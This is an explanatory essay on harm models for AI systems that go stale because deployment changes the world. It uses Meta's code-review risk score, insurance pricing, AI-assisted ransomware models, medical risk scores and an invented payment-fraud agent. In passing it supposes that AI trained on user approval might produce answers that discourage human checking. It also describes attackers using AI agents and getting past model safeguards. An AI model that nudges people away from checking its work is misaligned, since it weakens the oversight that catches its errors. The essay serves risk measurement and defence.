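# Harm models that go out of date because the AI's own deployment changes the world

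## What a harm model is and why using it can make it wrong

A harm model estimates the probability, size or average cost of bad outcomes from an AI system's actions. Companies use such models to decide which actions a system may take without a human check, and insurers use them to set premiums. Developers build them from past records, usually from before the system went into use. Once in use, the system prevents some harms, causes others and changes how people behave, so the outcomes stop resembling those records. Researchers call this performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the data that people later judge it on.

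### From single actions to total losses

The narrowest harm models score one action at a time. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta applies to every proposed change to its code. The Diff Risk Score ranks these changes, called diffs, by how likely each is to cause an incident in the live service. Meta tunes the score to catch many bad diffs while flagging few. One setting flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so a flagged diff is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

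A threshold turns the score into a decision. AI-written changes from sources with a good safety record can go live without human review if they rank among the safest 50% and pass several other checks. Other AI-written changes have to rank among the safest 20%. Changes that people write have to rank among the safest 5% by default.

A reward model scores how good an answer is, so it belongs to a wider class, value models. OpenAI trained one in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI fitted a model to give the preferred answer of each pair the higher score. In symbols, the model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for prompt x is

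$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only differences between scores matter here. A score of 3 on its own has no unit and corresponds to no probability of harm, which is worth remembering when someone proposes a reward model as a safety measure.

Total loss models estimate the loss from a whole activity. Insurers multiply exposure (the amount of activity, such as requests handled) by frequency (harmful events per unit of exposure) and severity (the average loss per event). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, uses the same calculation as the core of its pricing formula. It recommends metering AI use where possible, because a company's revenue is a crude guide to how much its agents do.

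Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the idea to attackers who use AI. For each of nine scenarios, such as ransomware against small firms, they estimate the expected annual loss in dollars from the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They start from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, then ask experts (and language models playing the role of experts) how each factor changes as AI improves. Most of the baseline statistics come from before attackers widely used AI. This makes them suitable for a baseline, but a model that used them to forecast losses today would already be out of date.

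In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) build the total from estimates of the probability and size of a claim for each monitored task. They work task by task because the same agent can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial workflow. Closed claim histories for AI agents do not exist yet, so the researchers tested their pricing on a simulated portfolio.

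### An invented example: screening payments

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to screen payment requests and hold the suspicious ones. Before the agent launched, 2 in every 1,000 requests were fraudulent and each fraud cost $500. The expected loss, or average loss per request, was therefore 0.002 × $500 = $1.00. One high-risk group had 10 frauds per 1,000 requests, so at the same $500 per fraud, its expected loss was $5.00 per request.

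The agent's developers train a model on requests from before launch, each labeled as fraudulent or not. The model gives each new request a probability of fraud, and the agent holds every request above a threshold. The model is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed ones. For example, among requests with a predicted probability of 1%, about 10 in 1,000 should prove fraudulent. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. A percentile threshold like Meta's does not depend on calibration, so if every diff became twice as risky overnight, the same half would still be classed as the safest.

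The average loss also depends on what the company divides by. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates everything an activity puts at risk from the part where the system's output influenced a decision. Within that part, it separates the decisions that a failure affected from those where harm followed. For the invented company, these are all payment requests, the requests where the agent's score made a difference, the ones it got wrong, and the ones where money was lost as a result. The $1.00 is an average over all requests, so a colleague who divides the same fraud losses by held requests only will get a different figure without making an arithmetic mistake. A low average also doesn't rule out a rare disaster, so *R-BED* requires a separate stress scenario for systems with authority to act at scale.

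### Predictions that change their own outcome

Once the invented agent goes live, it holds a fraudulent request from the high-risk group, so the money is not sent and the company records no fraud. If this happens often enough, the recorded fraud rate in that group drops below 10 per 1,000. An analyst who compares the predictions with the company's records could easily conclude that the model's estimates are too high and lower them. The prediction is self-negating, meaning that it makes its own outcome less likely.

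The standard example is traffic. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd driving home from a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation app predicts that a small country road will be fastest. Many drivers see the same prediction and take that road, and soon it is no longer the fastest. The prediction fails because the app measures current travel times, which leave out the drivers who are about to make the same choice. When the information is delayed, traffic can even swing back and forth between routes. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) analyses this pattern with a simple flow model.

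In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who follow the advice from 0% to 100%. At full adoption, drivers used up to 14% fewer distinct stretches of road. In heavy traffic in Rome, carbon dioxide emissions under one service ended up 9% higher than if nobody had followed it, although the services reduced emissions at low adoption. This is good evidence that navigation advice can crowd drivers onto the same roads. It is weaker evidence that the services' forecasts fail, because the researchers requested routes for typical traffic, so the services could not react to the jams. The study also focused mainly on road use and emissions rather than the gap between promised and actual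 travel times.

A self-fulfilling prediction makes its outcome more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default.

A randomised trial at a Mexican bank isolated the effect of a loan's price on default. *The Difficulties of Financial Inclusion via Large Banks* (Castellanos et al., 2019) reports that the bank assigned 162,000 credit-card borrowers to annual rates between 15% and 45%, and to different minimum payments, for 26 months. About 19% defaulted. A later version of the study, *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues), reports that cutting the rate by 30 percentage points reduced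 default by 2.5 points, but made no difference for the newest borrowers. Losing a job had seven times the effect. So a prediction of default that raises a borrower's rate can help make itself true, at least for this bank's established customers, but most of the default risk was there regardless of the rate.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples of both patterns. In one, a hospital's model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The prediction looks wrong because it was useful. In the other, a model predicts that a patient has a high chance of dying, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. This self-fulfilling error is more worrying for someone maintaining a harm model, because the prediction looks right and the usual check, comparing predictions with outcomes,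 doesn't detect the problem.

Calibration does not make the check reliable either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated within every subgroup on the outcomes it brings about and still have the largest possible prediction error.

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts how he illustrated it with an imaginary run on a bank. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, partly answered Morgenstern by showing that a public forecast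 can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell the argument in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the earlier paper. If the forecast and the outcome are both on a scale from 0 to 1, a forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low. So if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast on the scale must be exactly right. The proof does not show that anybody wants that outcome. In Merton's story, the forecast that the bank will fail is exactly right. Machine learning researchers paid little attention to this work until 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues circulated the first version of their paper and gave the problem a general mathematical form.

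### The distribution map

Their central device is the distribution map, a rule that gives, for each model someone could deploy, the distribution of cases and outcomes the world would then produce. Write θ for the settings of the deployed model (here including its threshold) and D(θ) for the resulting distribution. Standard machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption and judge a model by its average error on the data its own deployment produces:

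$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

Z is one case with its outcome, and ℓ is the prediction error, which machine-learning papers call "loss". The model's settings θ appear in both the error and the source of the data. The problem is hard because adjusting θ to reduce the error also changes the data on which the error has to be small. Retraining on fresh data changes θ again, and whether repeated retraining eventually settles is a separate question.

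For a harm model the interesting quantity is often the harm itself, in dollars. Replace ℓ with the cost h(Z) of each case:

$$H(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[h(Z)\big].$$

In the invented payments example, θ₀ stands for "no agent" and θ₁ for the agent as launched. The training data show that H(θ₀) is $1.00 per request, but they don't directly measure H(θ₁), however many past requests the company has on file.

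The basic map leaves out time, so deploying the same model twice has to produce the same distribution twice. That is a poor description of fraudsters who learn over several months, or of an economy going into recession. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) lets the map change from one round to the next, which makes it possible to separate outside drift, which would have happened without the system, from self-caused drift, which comes from deploying it. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each: an ageing population, which changes the patients whatever software the hospital runs, and a triage model that alters when patients arrive. For the payments company, a new scam that hits every firm in the industry is outside drift, while fraudsters splitting large payments into small ones to stay below the agent's threshold is self-caused drift.

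With H₀ for expected harm before launch and H₁ for expected harm some months later, the total change splits exactly:

$$H_1(\theta_1) - H_0(\theta_0) = \underbrace{\big[H_1(\theta_0) - H_0(\theta_0)\big]}_{\text{outside drift}} + \underbrace{\big[H_1(\theta_1) - H_1(\theta_0)\big]}_{\text{self-caused drift}}$$

The self-caused part matches what *R-BED* calls incremental loss, which is the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated alternative without it. It can be negative, and for a fraud screen it should be. H₁(θ₀), the harm there would be today if the agent had never launched, appears in both brackets, but nobody can observe it once the agent handles every request. Suppose the invented company still loses $1.00 per request six months after launch. The agent may be achieving nothing, or fraud across the industry may have doubled and the agent may be stopping half of it. The loss figure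 is the same in both cases, but switching the agent off would be harmless in the first and expensive in the second.

The two kinds of drift also need different fixes. Insurers have long had methods for adjusting old losses to outside trends, but self-caused drift starts again each time the company changes the model or the threshold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that actuarial tables for AI will quickly become outdated, and recommends testing the current system to make up for this. Such tests reflect changes in the system but help less with changes in the people around it, because a simulated deployment contains only the behaviour its designers thought to include.

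Meta's code review shows both kinds of change. AI coding tools raised the number of diffs per developer by 51% in a year and roughly doubled their size, which the Diff Risk Score did not cause. But Meta also changed how it uses the score. The score used to warn reviewers about risky diffs, and a colleague would normally still read the low-scoring ones. Now it helps decide which diffs skip human review. Adams and colleagues report that diffs going through the automated process cause incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other diffs, and that this held after Meta relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. That comparison can't establish whether skipping review causes harm, because the process selects safe diffs to begin with and would look good even if dropping the reviewers did some damage. A footnote gives more informative evidence. Experts went through all the incidents,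 which amounts to estimating H₁(θ₀) by hand, and apparently found none that a human reviewer would have caught.

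## Listing the ways deployment can change the harms

Self-caused drift can enter a harm model through any of its terms, so it makes sense to check them one at a time. Records contain only the harms that somebody noticed and reported, so the usual product of exposure, frequency and severity needs two more terms:

$$\text{recorded loss} = N \times f \times s \times d \times r$$

N is exposure, f is frequency, s is severity, d is the share of harmful events that anyone detects, and r is the share of detected events that get recorded. An analyst can list the ways deployment changes the harms by asking how it could change each term, in which direction and how fast.

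Listing the changes before looking at the data is useful because they can cancel out. In the invented payments example, suppose fraud doubles from 2 to 4 per 1,000 requests, while the company goes from detecting all fraud to detecting half. The recorded loss is still $1.00 per request, but the true loss is $2.00. One reaction can also change several terms at once. A fraudster who splits a $500 payment into five of $100 multiplies frequency by five and divides severity by five. The average loss stays the same, although the smaller payments may be harder to spot.

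*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, lists easier updating among the benefits of breaking a risk into causal steps. This holds when new evidence concerns a single step. But when people react to a deployment, as with the split payments, the other steps need rechecking too.

### Applying the list to a model of ransomware

The cyber misuse models that Murray and colleagues built are a good test, because they publish the reasoning behind one baseline in full. It concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized firms through unpatched web applications, steal their data and encrypt their systems. The most likely values are 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, and $815,000 of damage per success. The damage consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000, which allows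 for the 70% of victims who don't pay. Multiplied together, these come to about $104 million a year. (The model itself samples from wide, lopsided ranges, so its average will differ.)

The number of attempts would probably change first, because the figure of 200 is weighted towards an estimate based on staff time. The researchers had three estimates: 150 from the staff time available, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group needs to keep going. They leaned towards the 150. To get it, they assumed that six members work on attacks and that each attack takes about five person-days, which would allow six attacks a week. They then halved this because a small gang would struggle to manage so many. An AI agent that does the hands-on work removes much of that limit.

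The researchers' own results suggest the opposite. Attempts per group were not the largest source of change in any of their nine scenarios. The language models used in place of experts produced the argument that more attacks would attract the police and require more infrastructure. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had earlier forecast that AI tools would increase the volume of attacks on systems without security fixes by 2027. Its account of autumn 2026, described below, also fits a rise in attempts better than a rise in skill.

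The number of groups could follow soon after, since cheap tools let in people who could not previously have run an attack. A change in the chance of success is harder to notice, because that chance is the product of the success rates of nine steps, from getting in (60%) to encrypting the files (80%). If AI made an attacker 10% more likely to succeed at each step, no single step would look alarming, but the overall chance would rise from 6.4% to about 15%. Damage per attack would probably respond last, because it depends heavily on victims' finances and backups. It also fluctuates enough to hide a modest effect from AI. In surveys by the security company Sophos, which Murray and colleagues cite, the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025.

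Experts know least about the terms that seem likely to change first. The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 15% of the human ones, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. A rough count of real attempts would help someone maintaining this model more than another round of opinions about the nine steps.

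The initial models leave out two terms. They omit defenders' reactions, on the grounds that attackers will adopt AI faster, and they omit safeguards by assuming that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. To account for safeguards, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past them. A developer should add both terms, since its own releases can help defenders and its safeguards determine who gets access.

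*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a simpler formula that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that misuse causes harm. This formula has a worse gap because it can't represent a surge in the number of attacks. Once misuse is certain, its probability is 1, whether there are ten attacks or ten thousand.

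### Prevention, less checking and adapting attackers

When the system prevents a harm, that harm becomes less frequent, as with the hospital patient whose predicted readmission never happens. AI is doing something similar for software. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credits AI with finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster than ever.

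But fixes prevent harm only where people install them. Criminals study new patches to learn what was broken. Murray and colleagues cite UK guidance that a working exploit usually circulates within a week, and that 10% of devices may still lack a patch after four months. So a system that finds more flaws can make attacks less frequent for organisations that update quickly and more frequent for those that don't.

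People may also check a system's output less once it seems reliable, so more errors get through and go undetected for longer. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%. This is strong evidence that people follow bad advice, but a single experiment doesn't show whether they check less after months of use.

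*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, that matters for any harm model that counts on people to take over when the system fails. Training AI on users' approval could worsen the loss of skill if it rewards answers that discourage checking.

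Companies also give a system more authority when it proves reliable. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that autonomy affects both the frequency and the severity of claims. A harm model fitted to a supervised drafting tool goes out of date when someone connects the tool to a payment system, even if the AI itself has not changed.

Attackers have the strongest reason to adapt. According to figures that Murray and colleagues collected, the average time that ransomware groups spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. The security company that produced the figures thinks attackers sped up because defenders had become better at spotting early signs of an attack. The ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both stealing and encrypting data, increasingly just steals it. Neither change required AI, which suggests that a year is already a long time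 to go without updating an attack model.

People who aren't criminals may also adapt. Fybish and Susnjak imagine patients who learn that a "high-risk" label brings extra care and exaggerate their symptoms to get it. The model's inputs then become less informative, though the patients' health hasn't changed.

### Growth, new users and reporting

Growing use raises total harm even when the rate of harm per use is constant. The blueprint *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that companies' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. A count of AI incidents that tripled over the same period would therefore be compatible with a falling rate per dollar spent. But spending is a crude measure of use, and the blueprint lists biases on both sides of its comparison of incidents with usage.

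A change in who uses the system can change the average risk without changing anyone's individual risk. In the invented payments company, suppose one request in nine comes from a high-risk group with 10 frauds per 1,000 requests, and the rest have 1 per 1,000. That gives the overall rate of 2 per 1,000. If customers in the high-risk group like the faster service and their share doubles to two in nine, the overall rate becomes 3 per 1,000 and the expected loss rises from $1.00 to $1.50. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift. It is the easiest kind of change to correct, since the analyst only has to reweight the groups. Reweighting doesn't correct for prevention, because prevention changes the link between a case's features and its outcome.

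The reporting of harms can change just as much. In a 2025 UK government survey cited by Murray and colleagues, 43% of businesses said they had identified a breach or attack in the past year. The figure had fallen because fewer small firms identified phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people. These firms may have received less phishing, but the survey would show the same drop if AI had made the messages so convincing that fewer firms noticed them.

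Rules and contracts also change what people report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, which would raise the number of reported incidents as soon as it took effect. Many AI losses now fall under cyber or liability policies that don't mention AI. When insurers write separate AI cover, they will start recording such losses as AI claims.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the cyber models, suggests reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage but yearly estimates of real harm show no effect. This is sensible, because the model may well be wrong. But defenders may also have prevented the damage, or victims may not have noticed it, and in either case lowering the estimate would be a mistake.

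### When other developers' systems move the baseline

A developer may judge its system by marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would happen without it. The answer depends on what else is available. If S is the set of other AI systems and H is expected harm, the marginal risk of system i is

$$M_i = H(S \cup \{i\}) - H(S).$$

Suppose two open models give attackers the same help, and attackers need only one of them. Removing one model would not reduce harm, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though removing both would eliminate all the harm they add. As rivals release stronger systems, the marginal risk of a developer's unchanged system can fall while total risk rises.

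Murray and colleagues avoid this by using a no-AI baseline from a time when models could do little. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Nobody can collect such a baseline again, because attack data from 2026 already include the effects of AI.

Developers' safety frameworks have used both kinds of baseline. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a fixed one when it measures how much a model helps a novice create a biological threat compared with the tools available in 2021. But it also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI first confirms that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar provision, justified on the grounds that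 Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

A fixed baseline becomes a poor description of the world, but it allows releases to be compared against the same standard. A moving baseline reflects more realistically what one company can achieve alone. However, each release can then justify weaker safeguards for the next company's release, so I would want any framework that uses a moving baseline to report total risk as well.

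### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Security teams originally built such tools to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run, often using cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. They exploit no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

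Judging by the NCSC's account, attackers' use of AI probably increased the number of attacks. The agency investigates incidents and can often see which tools an attacker used, and its description closely matches the attempts term. The size of the increase is unclear because Martin reports no count of attacks. Even a count of reported breaches would depend on the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate, and the shares of breaches that firms detect and report. If attempts, detection and reporting each doubled, reports would rise eightfold. Better detection is plausible because the current frameworks are "noisy" and easy to spot. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, in which case detected attacks could fall even as actual attacks rise.

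Reports also arrive after breaches, sometimes long after, and one breach at a shared supplier can produce reports from many customers. Attacks were already increasing before these tools spread. Security on Screen, a trade news site, reported that the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. As late as 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found vulnerabilities, according to Martin's earlier article. The two NCSC accounts are compatible if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses, but they show how quickly the situation can change.

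None of this evidence is enough to attribute the increase to a particular developer's deployment. That would require knowing which models the attackers used and what they would have done without them. A company whose model had tight safeguards could still see more attacks on its customers. In its harm model, this increase would be outside drift, even though other companies' AI caused it.

### When everyone acts on the same model

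The channels above each start with one system. Finance offers the clearest example of what happens when many firms measure risk the same way. A bank's value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1 in 100. Banks estimate it from past price movements and often cap it.

Jon Danielsson, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), argued that estimates of market risk fail in a crisis because market data depend on how people in the market behave. One small bank has little effect on prices. But if many banks use similar models and prices fall sharply, measured risk rises, the banks hit their risk limits, and they all sell to get back under them. Their selling pushes prices down further, which raises measured risk again. Data from calm years show little of this, since few banks were near their limits. Danielsson concluded that a risk model breaks down when regulators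 use it to control risk.

Endogenous risk is risk that the people inside a system create and amplify by reacting to it. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2003) illustrates this with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. If a thousand people walk independently, the chance that they all fall into step is practically zero. But when the bridge moved sideways, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which pushed it further. Treating the walkers as independent badly underestimates the risk, however much data there is on how individuals walk.

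AI deployments have some of the same conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, and Zhu warns that shared models can turn what look like local risks into correlated losses. Fraud screening has no market price to drive a spiral, so the analogy is incomplete, but two effects still seem likely. A fraudster who finds a gap in a widely used screen can exploit it at every firm that uses it. And the first firm to adopt a good screen may benefit partly by driving fraudsters to other firms, a benefit that shrinks as those firms adopt it too. A trial at one company would measure that early benefit accurately but overstate the benefit each firm can expect once the whole industry uses the screen.

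### The payments example, channel by channel

For the invented payments company, the completed list could look like this, with the fastest changes first. The speeds are judgements rather than measurements.

| Channel | Direction | Likely speed | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention by the agent | Lowers frequency, most of all in the high-risk group | From the first day | Outcomes of a small random sample of requests that the agent would have held but let through |
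| Changes in reporting and claiming | Raises or lowers recorded losses; true losses stay the same | Days after a change in refund rules; otherwise months | Delay between payment and complaint; complaints per confirmed fraud; dates of rule changes |
| Fraudsters who adapt | Raises frequency; may lower severity and detection | Weeks to months | Payments just below the threshold; linked small payments to one recipient |
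| Staff who check less | Lowers detection; raises losses when the agent is wrong | Months | Time spent per review; share of planted test frauds that staff catch |
| Growth and new customers | Raises total losses; average rises if the high-risk share grows | Months | Requests and fraud rate by customer group |
| Other developers' systems | Raises frequency if they help fraudsters; lowers it if they protect customers | Sudden, after a release | Fraud at firms without the agent; tools identified in investigations |
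| Many firms using the same screen | Makes losses occur together; reduces any benefit from displaced fraud | Slow as firms adopt it, then sudden when someone finds a gap | Share of firms using the same provider; the same fraud pattern at several firms in one week |

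## Measuring how far the deployment moves the outcomes

An analyst measuring these effects first has to decide which of two risks to estimate. In the invented payments example, risk without action is what the fraud rate would be if the agent let every request through. In the high-risk group, this was 10 per 1,000 before launch. Risk with action is the fraud rate when the agent holds suspicious requests. Suppose the agent stops half the fraud in this group, so the company now records 5 per 1,000. A forecast of next month's losses should use the 5, but a decision about whether to hold a request should use the 10, because it depends on what would happen if the agent let the request through.

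### Two risks that share a name

People call both figures the fraud rate, and the two were equal before launch because no agent was acting yet. If the developers refit the model to post-launch records and use it to decide what to hold, the agent will treat the group as half as risky as it is.

Medical researchers have made this mistake repeatedly. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) collects several examples. One model estimated the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk. They had done well in the past because hospitals often gave them intensive care, which they would have lost if doctors had followed the model. UK doctors use another model, QRISK3, to help decide who should start taking statins to prevent heart disease. Its developers ignored statins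 that patients started during follow-up, so someone can appear to be low-risk because similar people went on to take the drug.

Fitting the model only to cases where nobody acted doesn't solve the problem. A New Zealand model gives a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If she enters the same details without the medication, the estimate drops to 8%. That isn't a reason for her to stop taking it. Doctors probably prescribed the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, so the untreated patients were healthier to begin with. Similarly, the payments agent let through the requests it judged safe, so their fraud rate is a poor guide to the rate among the requests it held.

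*Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) compares four definitions of risk for patients who may start a treatment. The first counts bad outcomes whether or not patients start treatment, the second also counts starting treatment as a bad outcome, the third counts only bad outcomes that happen before treatment starts, and the fourth is the risk patients would face if the treatment didn't exist. Only the fourth can inform the decision to start treatment. A company that counts every held request as fraud is using the second definition and will overstate the risk, because some of those requests were legitimate.

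When people consult a model repeatedly, "without action" also needs a time span. The risk of letting one request through today differs from the risk of never holding anything from that customer. For this reason, *Risk-based decision making* (2023) recommends tying each risk estimate to a defined strategy.

### Leaving a random sample untouched

The most direct way to observe risk without action is to leave a random set of cases alone. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical risk scores. Doctors treat patients in the holdout set as they would if the score did not exist, and developers fit the next version of the score only to those patients. Patients who got a score but no treatment can't substitute for a random holdout set, because a doctor usually had a reason not to treat them.

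*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, describes a model that performed much worse when the company retrained it a year later. Manapat attributes most of the drop to the earlier model rather than to fraudsters adapting. The earlier model had blocked so much fraud that the new training data contained few examples of it. Manapat writes in the abstract of an earlier talk that if a model blocks some types of fraud more than others, its successor will be biased towards the types that remain.

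The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would block, and count each one 20 times. Manapat illustrates this with made-up numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. The company lets 5,000 of these through and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds score below the threshold, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

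If frauds occur independently, a count of n frauds has a relative standard error of about 1/√n, so the invented company needs to count 25 frauds for a relative standard error of 20%. At 10 frauds per 1,000 requests, it has to leave 2,500 high-risk requests unheld. Holding them would have stopped half of the frauds, so the measurement costs the company an extra 12.5 × $500 = $6,250 in losses. In return, it gets an estimate of 10 frauds per 1,000 with a standard error of 2. Comparing this with the recorded rate of 5 per 1,000 gives an estimate that the agent stops about 50% of fraud, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

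For a relative standard error e, the general formula is

$$\text{extra loss} = \frac{1}{e^2} \times \text{share of harm that action prevents} \times \text{average loss per event}.$$

The cost of an untouched sample depends mostly on how bad each fraud is, not on how common fraud is. In a group with only 1 fraud per 1,000 requests, the company would need 25,000 untouched requests, but these would still contain 25 frauds and cost $6,250. Halving the error would cost four times as much. If each event were a death instead of a fraud, the same sample would cause 12 or 13 deaths.

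That is plainly unacceptable, as are other severe or irreversible harms. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues rule out a holdout set wherever leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable, though they accept that later versions of the model will then be worse and give everyone less accurate scores. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the loss from these errors grows at least in proportion to the population N without a holdout set, but only as N^(2/3) with a well-chosen holdout set and frequent updates.

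One example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gives an ideal holdout set of about 10,300 and another gives about 13,300. The expected number of cases is almost the same (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little. The calculation used synthetic data and assumes that doctors don't apply what they have learned from the score to patients in the holdout set.

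A company can reduce the cost by letting through fewer of the high-scoring cases. Manapat recommends this, and suggests giving the team a monthly budget for deliberate fraud losses. Each payment let through is then weighted by one divided by its probability of being let through. This works well for choosing a threshold, because most of the information comes from borderline payments. It is less reliable for measuring how much fraud the model prevents in total, because one fraud that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being let through counts as 1,000 frauds.

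Fraudsters can also exploit the sample. If 5% of attempts get through at random, someone who makes 20 attempts will succeed once on average. Drawing the sample by account rather than by request would help.

A more basic limitation is that the sample contains only requests that still arrive. If the agent has driven some fraudsters away, their requests are missing from the untouched sample too. The method therefore shows what would happen without any blocking, as Manapat says it does, only if fraudsters don't choose their targets based on who blocks them. Otherwise the sample underestimates how much harm there would be today without the agent.

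Where deliberate exposure is unacceptable, analysts can try to estimate from ordinary records what the risk would be if nobody acted. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) estimates the risk of heart disease without statins from patients who stayed off them, giving more weight to those whose characteristics made them likely to start. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) applies related corrections when judging how well a risk score performs, and tests them on records from a child welfare hotline. Such corrections require records of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. They also require some similar cases in which nobody acted, and there are none above a threshold if the agent holds every request that exceeds it.

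### Predicting from predictions

Another approach is to record each prediction and use it as an input to a second model, which predicts the outcome from the features of the case and the prediction together. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), work out when this succeeds. The quantity they want is

$$M(x,\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X = x,\ do(\hat{Y} = \hat{y})\big],$$

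the average outcome Y for a case with features x if someone set its prediction to ŷ. A company that knew M could estimate the effect of a new model before launching it.

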